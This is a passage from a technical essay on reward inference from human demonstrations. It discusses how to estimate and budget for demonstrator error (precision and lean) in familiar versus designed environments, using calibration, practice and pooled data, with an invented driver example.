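A survey question has no dynamics for people to misjudge. If a survey asks the driver to choose between a motorway that takes twenty minutes and a riverside road that takes thirty, she doesn't need to know the city, change gear or notice a sign. The visitor to the island would not underrate the ferry if told in the question that it runs nine days in ten. Near-ties and ignored attributes can still cause problems, though a softmax model with the right precision already allows for near-ties. Novelty, the main concern with designed environments, plays only a small part in these surveys. The loss of consistency in the 44 experiments therefore supports the claim that people answer informative questions less reliably, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

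Comparing a person's survey answers with her behaviour could show how much of her error comes from the environment. A designer could describe the foreign junction to the driver, ask which road she would take, and then observe what she does there. If she chooses the riverside road in the survey but takes the motorway when driving, something other than her liking for quiet roads probably affected her decision at the junction. The comparison isn't decisive, because people may choose differently when they don't have to live with the result, and a written description leaves out things she might care about, such as the view.

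Louviere, Street and colleagues argue that different versions of a survey can change people's apparent price sensitivity or their consistency. If everyone gets an individual version, a researcher cannot separate these effects from real differences between people. A learner that designs separate mazes for each demonstrator has the same problem. Louviere, Street and colleagues also object to choosing later questions based on earlier answers, because this may bias the sample. This objection is weaker for a Bayesian learner with the right human model, which can use every answer regardless of how it chose the question, but researchers can't count on having the right model.

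The formula for precision over a series of questions is also easy to adapt by replacing the position t with the number of runs in a layout, or the number of squares that differ from a practised maze. The falling precision proposed above for the simulated demonstrators is a formula of this type. Fitting one doesn't require a known reward, since the same weights apply throughout and only relative precision has to be estimated. If the driver's choices imply a weight of 0.5 on quiet at home and 0.3 abroad, and she has no lean towards either road, her precision abroad is 60 per cent of her precision at home, whatever the true weight is.

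## Budgeting for demonstrator error

Comparing the driver's choices at home and abroad gives her relative precision only if she has no lean. In the running example she has one. Her choices imply a weight on quiet of 0.5 at home and 0.2 abroad, so the comparison would put her precision abroad at 40 per cent of its usual value, when it is 60 per cent. A designer who wants to use the foreign roads has to measure her errors or reduce them, and both use demonstrations that could have gone into learning the reward.

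### Calibration with a stated reward

In a calibration task, the designer tells the person which reward to pursue and measures how far her choices depart from it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports tests of this on simulated grids. The researchers gave the demonstrator four known rewards, asked for five responses to each, and fitted the precision that made the twenty responses most probable. They then asked for five responses under an unknown reward. When the demonstrator was very noisy, a learner with the fitted precision inferred the reward much better than one that assumed a precision of 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value.

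Fitting a precision also helped with some systematic errors, improving inference for simulated people who discounted the future too heavily or cared only about the most intense moments of an experience. It did not help with people who misjudged the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting precision changed from one reward to the next, so a precision measured under a stated reward was wrong for the person's own reward. This matters for designed environments because someone in an unfamiliar place is likely to misjudge what her actions will lead to.

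Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five stated rewards. Slippery controls made demonstrating harder than comparing. For each person and reward, the researchers fitted the precision to that person's responses under the other four rewards. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference to inference from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of response to request.

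The researchers fitted only a precision, but the designer also needs to measure the driver's lean, which takes more than one stated weight. If the designer tells the driver to act as though quiet had a weight of +0.5, she takes the quieter foreign road 65 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 0.6. A precision of 0.6 with a lean of −0.3 explains this, but so does a precision of 0.4 with no lean. So the designer also asks her to act as though the weight were −0.5, and she takes the quieter road 23 per cent of the time, a log-odds of −1.2. The lean is the average of the two log-odds, −0.3. The precision is their difference, 1.8, divided by the difference in stated value, 3, which gives 0.6.

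The main objection is that people may not be able to adopt a reward on request. The researchers admit they assume that they can "incept" one into a person's head, though they cite a driving simulator in which this kind of calibration worked. Suppose that the driver adds the stated weight to her own weight of 0.5 instead of replacing it. Her log-odds become 1.5 and −0.3. The designer still calculates the right precision, but gets a lean of +0.6 instead of −0.3, attributes all her later choices of quiet roads to the lean, and infers that her weight on quiet is zero. If she carries over only a quarter of her own weight, the estimate is a quarter too low.

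A designer could avoid the pretence by paying the demonstrator a known amount per unit of quiet on top of her existing preferences, as Amin, Jiang and Singh did in theory to fix the scale of a reward. The change in her log-odds as the payment changes gives her precision but not her lean, because the lean and her own liking for quiet both stay constant while the payment varies. To find the lean, the designer would also need pairs of roads with different leverage, which reveal it if it is the same for every pair. Nobody seems to have tried this combination.

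Learning much more than two numbers from calibration may make reward inference less accurate. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, using tasks with known rewards, and then used the network to infer unknown rewards. This corrected for some biases, but the network's inaccuracies added far more error than the correction removed. A simple model with a slightly wrong assumption did better. Their method also relies on the person planning in the same way in "sufficiently similar environments", and they expect people to have different biases in different tasks. A calibration in one foreign city may therefore hold in another, but probably not on a mountain road.

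### Practice before recording

Practice rounds are meant to remove demonstrator error rather than measure it. Choice surveys and the Lunar Lander players provide weak evidence that practice works. Robot studies often include practice, but usually give everyone the same amount, so they cannot show its effect.

Practice corrects only the beliefs that a person tests. The island visitor who underrates the ferry takes the bridge, so she never learns how often the ferry runs. Twenty practice trips would not correct her error and might make taking the bridge a habit. A designer should therefore set practice goals that take people to unfamiliar parts of the environment, for instance by asking the visitor to use the ferry a few times.

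Practice rounds with stated goals can also serve as calibration tasks. The designer should then fit precision and lean to the later rounds, because the early ones would understate how reliable the demonstrator is by the time recording starts. Mixing a few calibration tasks in with the recorded ones would show whether she is still improving.

The theoretical guarantee of Villin and colleagues allows many runs in one environment, at least 10,000 per round when each run has 100 steps. It doesn't cover discarded practice rounds, which still take the demonstrator's time.

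### Small changes to a practised environment

A designer could also restrict the learner to environments close to one the person already knows, such as mazes that differ from it by at most three walls. This makes Shah and colleagues' assumption about similar environments more plausible. However, the learner gets less information about the reward and may be unable to identify some parts of it.

There is a little evidence that people find small changes easier. In a robot study by Merker and colleagues, one participant preferred to watch the robot's attempt before demonstrating, because they then only had to provide the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". That remark is about correcting a movement, though, and nobody has measured how people's errors grow with the number of changed walls.

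People may not notice small changes. Someone who walks a familiar maze without thinking will miss a new opening, and the learner will take her detour as evidence of lava. A large change at least makes her look around. Telling people what has changed takes little effort and should remove much of this error, but it may also draw attention to the new route and lead them to use it more than they otherwise would.

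A designer can also change the familiar environment gradually. Once a person has practised a maze with one changed wall, the designer can change another, so that after ten steps the person is familiar with a maze quite unlike the first. This proposal combines the two remedies, but it requires practice at every step.

### A budget of 100 demonstrations

The invented numbers for the driver can be used to compare these plans. As before, her weight on quiet is 0.5, the foreign roads differ by 3, and her precision and lean there are 0.6 and −0.3. The errors come from the approximate formulas used earlier.

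| Plan | What it assumes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 choices on familiar roads | No errors at home | 0.043 |
| 100 foreign choices, errors ignored | – | 0.095 |
| 40 calibration choices, 60 for inference | Same errors in both | 0.090 |
| 58 calibration choices, 42 for inference | Same errors in both | 0.079 |
| 60 for inference, 400 calibration choices shared by ten inferences | Same errors in all ten | 0.029 |
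| 30 practice rounds, then 70 foreign choices | Practice halves both errors | 0.031 |
| 100 choices between roads that differ by 1.4 | Errors grow smoothly with leverage | 0.029 |
| 100 choices between roads that differ by 1.4 | Full errors appear at once | 0.19 |

Calibration is a poor use of a small budget. In the third plan, the designer divides the 40 calibration choices equally between stated weights of +0.5 and −0.5. With twenty choices each, the measured log-odds are so uncertain that the final estimate has a standard error of 0.30, which is as large as the bias that calibration removes. The variance is

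(1 / (x² · β²)) · (1/n + 1/m) / (p · (1 − p))

where n is the 60 choices used for inference, m is the 20 made under the stated weight of +0.5, and p is 0.65, the share of quiet choices in both. The choices made under −0.5 drop out because her true weight happens to equal +0.5. The designer doesn't know that and needs them anyway. The formula is probably too optimistic for so few choices. About once in 300 calibrations, chance would make the two shares equal or reverse their order, and the estimate would then be meaningless.

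For a single inference, a bigger budget doesn't make the foreign roads better than the familiar ones either. With a 40–60 split, the error on foreign roads is about 9.0/N for N demonstrations, compared with 4.26/N on familiar roads. Calibration is worthwhile when several inferences share it. If each inference contributes 40 calibration choices to a common pool, the foreign roads give a lower error from the fourth inference on, and with ten inferences the error is about a third lower than on familiar roads.

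The ten inferences could concern ten people, or ten preferences of one person. Pooling across people assumes that they make the same errors, which was roughly true of the Lunar Lander players. A driver with a precision of 0.7 among others with 0.6 would get an estimate 0.08 too high, which adds 0.007 to her error. An error in the shared calibration would also push all ten estimates in the same direction, so averaging them would not cancel it.

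Practice looks better in the table because it needs no estimate of β or b, but the assumption that it halves both errors is a guess. Thirty rounds of practice would have to remove nearly two-fifths of the driver's errors to beat the familiar roads. The two rows for roads that differ by 1.4 make different assumptions about how errors arise. If errors grow gradually as the roads depart from her routine, this modest change is as good as the pooled calibration and requires no extra tasks. If any departure produces the full error, it is the worst plan in the table, because the small difference between the roads does little to dilute the lean.

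### Directing attention to neglected features

Some errors come from inattention and not from a lack of practice, and the designer can reduce them by telling the person what to attend to. Merker and colleagues developed this idea in *Robots That Know What to Ask* for their coffee-carrying robot, using the model that gives each feature of the task its own precision:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(τ) )

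Here φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i along the path τ, θᵢ is its weight in the reward, and βᵢ is how consistently the person attends to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ explains the demonstrations equally well.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies, since a feature the person attends to should have similar values every time. To learn how much variation is normal, it simulates demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and records each feature's spread when they attend to it and when they ignore it. A language model first removes features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

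When the robot combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives the neglected feature a low precision and the others a high one in the original demonstrations, and does the reverse in the new ones. With simulated people who gave ten ordinary demonstrations and up to five targeted ones, this approach recovered the reward faster than requests about random features, and came close to a robot that knew which features the person had neglected.

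Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on twelve people with a real robot arm. They told everyone about all four goals (keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and from people). Each person taught the robot under three conditions, with three practice demonstrations in each. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, and the researchers made sure it named the right one.

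Demonstrations from the third condition improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while those from the other two made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. The benefit came mostly from the separate precisions. When the researchers treated the third condition's demonstrations like all the others, the reward became worse by 0.017. When they applied the separate precisions in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, applying them is justified only in the third condition, because it is the only one in which the robot knew what it had asked people to attend to.

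The request did change how people taught, since they varied more on the features it didn't mention. But it was ambiguous: when told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as possible. Compared with the plain request, the spread between people on the named feature more than doubled in the laptop task and more than quadrupled in the task about keeping away from a person. A robot that pooled demonstrations from several people could wrongly infer from this disagreement that people were ignoring the feature. Workload hardly differed between the conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's attempt and two preferred the plain request.

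A designer of environments can use both parts of the method by naming what is new in a maze before the person starts and giving the runs in that maze their own precision. Merker and colleagues tuned their two precision values on simulated people, so the values are still a guess about real people.

### Estimating precision together with the reward

Estimating the precisions from the demonstrations would take less effort, but this is impossible in a single environment without further information, because behaviour depends only on the product of precision and reward.

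Limits on the reward can also provide information. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimates a person's utility function and the size of her random errors together, using her choices between pairs of options and prior knowledge of how she deals with risk. A utility of this kind has no natural zero or unit, so an analyst can set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 and measure the errors against that range. A Bayesian learner can do something similar by averaging over possible rewards, which *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* suggests for cases where nobody can state a reward. The precision it estimates then depends on how large it expected the weights to be.

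Another source is a reward that stays the same while the precision changes. Yamagata et al., in *Relatively Rational*, consider feedback from several people who share the same preferences but differ in reliability. Their choices determine the ratios between their precisions without calibration data. Agents trained on the resulting rewards did better than agents trained on rewards estimated by assuming equal precision. One person in several environments poses the same mathematical problem, provided that her reward is constant and she has no systematic bias.

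This makes it worthwhile to mix familiar and designed environments, but mixing helps little if the learner assumes the same precision in both. The earlier driver had a precision of 2 at home, where her roads differed only in speed, and 0.5 abroad, where they differed only in quiet. A learner that assumed 2 everywhere wrongly concluded that she cared more about speed than quiet. Suppose the learner also shows her some foreign roads that differ in speed. If it still assumes a precision of 2, it infers weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.5 on quiet from her foreign choices, and 1 on speed from her choices at home. Her weight on speed must be the same in both places, so her precision abroad is a quarter of its value at home. Multiplying the foreign weight on quiet by four gives the correct value of 2.

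The extra foreign choices go to a feature the learner already understands. The correction is right only if the demonstrator is equally careless about speed and quiet when abroad. If she watches the speed limit but ignores the scenery, the learner needs a precision for each feature as well as for each place.

Mixing also limits the damage from errors that no precision parameter captures. Tang and colleagues proved a bound on prediction error that multiplies the squared error of the best available model by a ratio. The ratio is how often a situation occurs in later use divided by how often it occurred in the training data, taken for the situation where this is largest. If half of the driver's later journeys are at home but only 5 per cent of the recorded choices were, the ratio is 10. Recording a quarter of the choices at home lowers it to 2. The bound is about predicting behaviour, so it applies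 only loosely to the reward behind that behaviour.

### Discounting the predicted information

When choosing an environment, the learner should also consider how unreliable it estimates the person to be there. Expected information gain already accounts for the person's own uncertainty, as Bıyık and colleagues stressed, but it does so correctly only if it uses the right precision. With a separate precision for each environment, the learner lowers its estimate of an unfamiliar maze's value before anyone walks it.

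A learner that assumes the wrong precision, or level of reliability, for a person's feedback can ask for the wrong type of feedback or misinterpret the answers. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* simulates a person with a precision of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for both often asked for the wrong type, and correcting the precision it used to choose questions greatly improved the result. In another simulation, where the learner assumed too high a precision for every type, correcting the precision it used to interpret answers mattered more. Even when the precision was the same for all types, the best type depended on it. Demonstrations were more informative from reliable people and comparisons from unreliable ones, because an unreliable person who can do anything will often do something that reveals nothing about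 the reward.

A correct precision still leaves some bias, since the designer's estimates of β and b are never exact. A simple proposal is to treat the remaining bias as random, as Draper and Guttman did with the missing terms of a model, and to guess its typical size a. If each choice in an environment supplies I units of information, n choices are then worth

n · I / (1 + n · I · a²)

units. The first few choices count almost fully, but the total can never exceed 1/a².

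Suppose the designer estimates the driver's foreign precision as 0.7 and her lean as −0.2, each off by 0.1. This leaves a bias of 0.12, and each foreign choice supplies about one unit of information, compared with 0.235 at home. If the designer allows for that bias, the rule picks foreign roads about 74 times, then switches to home roads because another foreign choice would add less information than one at home. With 500 demonstrations and a weighted average of the home and foreign estimates, the mean squared error is 0.007, compared with 0.009 if all the choices are at home and 0.016 if all are abroad.

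The rule can fail when the allowance is too small. If the designer assumes no errors outside the home environment but keeps the allowance of 0.12, the real bias is 0.3, and the rule produces an error of 0.014, which is worse than staying in the home environment. The rule of Tang and colleagues serves a similar purpose without a fixed allowance, but they tested it only in simulations, none of which involved reward identification.

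### Testing whether one reward fits everywhere

Designers can check the allowance for demonstrator error against the demonstrations, because a single reward should explain the person's behaviour in every environment. The simplest test is to estimate the reward separately from the familiar and the designed environment and compare the two estimates. The warm-up phase that Villin and colleagues use already provides suitable data.

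Even with the 210 choices in each place calculated earlier, the test would miss the driver's original errors about half the time. Detecting them four times out of five takes about 410 choices in each place, roughly ten times the number at which the foreign roads lose their advantage. Ten drivers with the same errors and similar weights could supply these choices together, with each making about 41 in each place.

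Passing the test therefore does not prove that the model is right. After 50 choices in each environment, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.31, so the test can hardly distinguish a bias of 0.3 from none. It is more useful to base the allowance on the largest difference consistent with the data. The test also finds nothing when the environments have no feature in common or when the person makes the same error in all of them.

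The method of Kim and colleagues, which limits each demonstrator's loss, could provide a version that doesn't assume a softmax. A designer could limit the loss in each environment instead, then tighten the limits until no reward satisfies them all, to see how much error each environment requires. The designer would first have to fix the size of the reward, because a reward of zero satisfies every limit.

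### Choosing between a familiar and a designed environment

These remedies can be combined into a procedure. Few of its steps have been tried on people, and nobody has tested the whole.

1. Check whether familiar environments can reveal the parts of the reward that matter, using the rank test of Rolland and colleagues or the curvature calculated by Villin and colleagues. If they can, and the budget covers the demonstrations they need, use them and stop. Proofs and simulations support both calculations.
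2. Otherwise, pick a candidate environment by expected information gain, leaving out any in which the person cannot reach a goal. Studies with people support information gain for choosing comparison questions. The exclusion is a proposal.
3. Explain what is new in the environment and let the person practise there, with goals that take her to the unfamiliar parts. Merker and colleagues tested naming a neglected feature, but the effect of practice in designed environments is untested.
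4. Fit her precision and lean to the last practice rounds. Share the calibration among several people or tasks if their errors look alike, and skip it if there will be only one or two inferences. The study with seven people supports fitting a precision. Fitting a lean and sharing the calibration are proposals.
5. Predict the error for the actual number of demonstrations in both environments, including an allowance for the remaining bias. If the familiar environment wins, try a candidate that is closer to it. This is a proposal based on the worked example.
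6. Record demonstrations in both environments, make sure that at least one feature varies in both, and fit a separate precision to each. Separate precisions have helped with different people and with different kinds of demonstration, but not yet with different environments.
7. Estimate the reward from each environment alone. If the estimates differ by more than the allowance and chance can explain, increase the allowance and return to step 5. This is also a proposal, and with fewer than a few hundred demonstrations it will catch only large errors.
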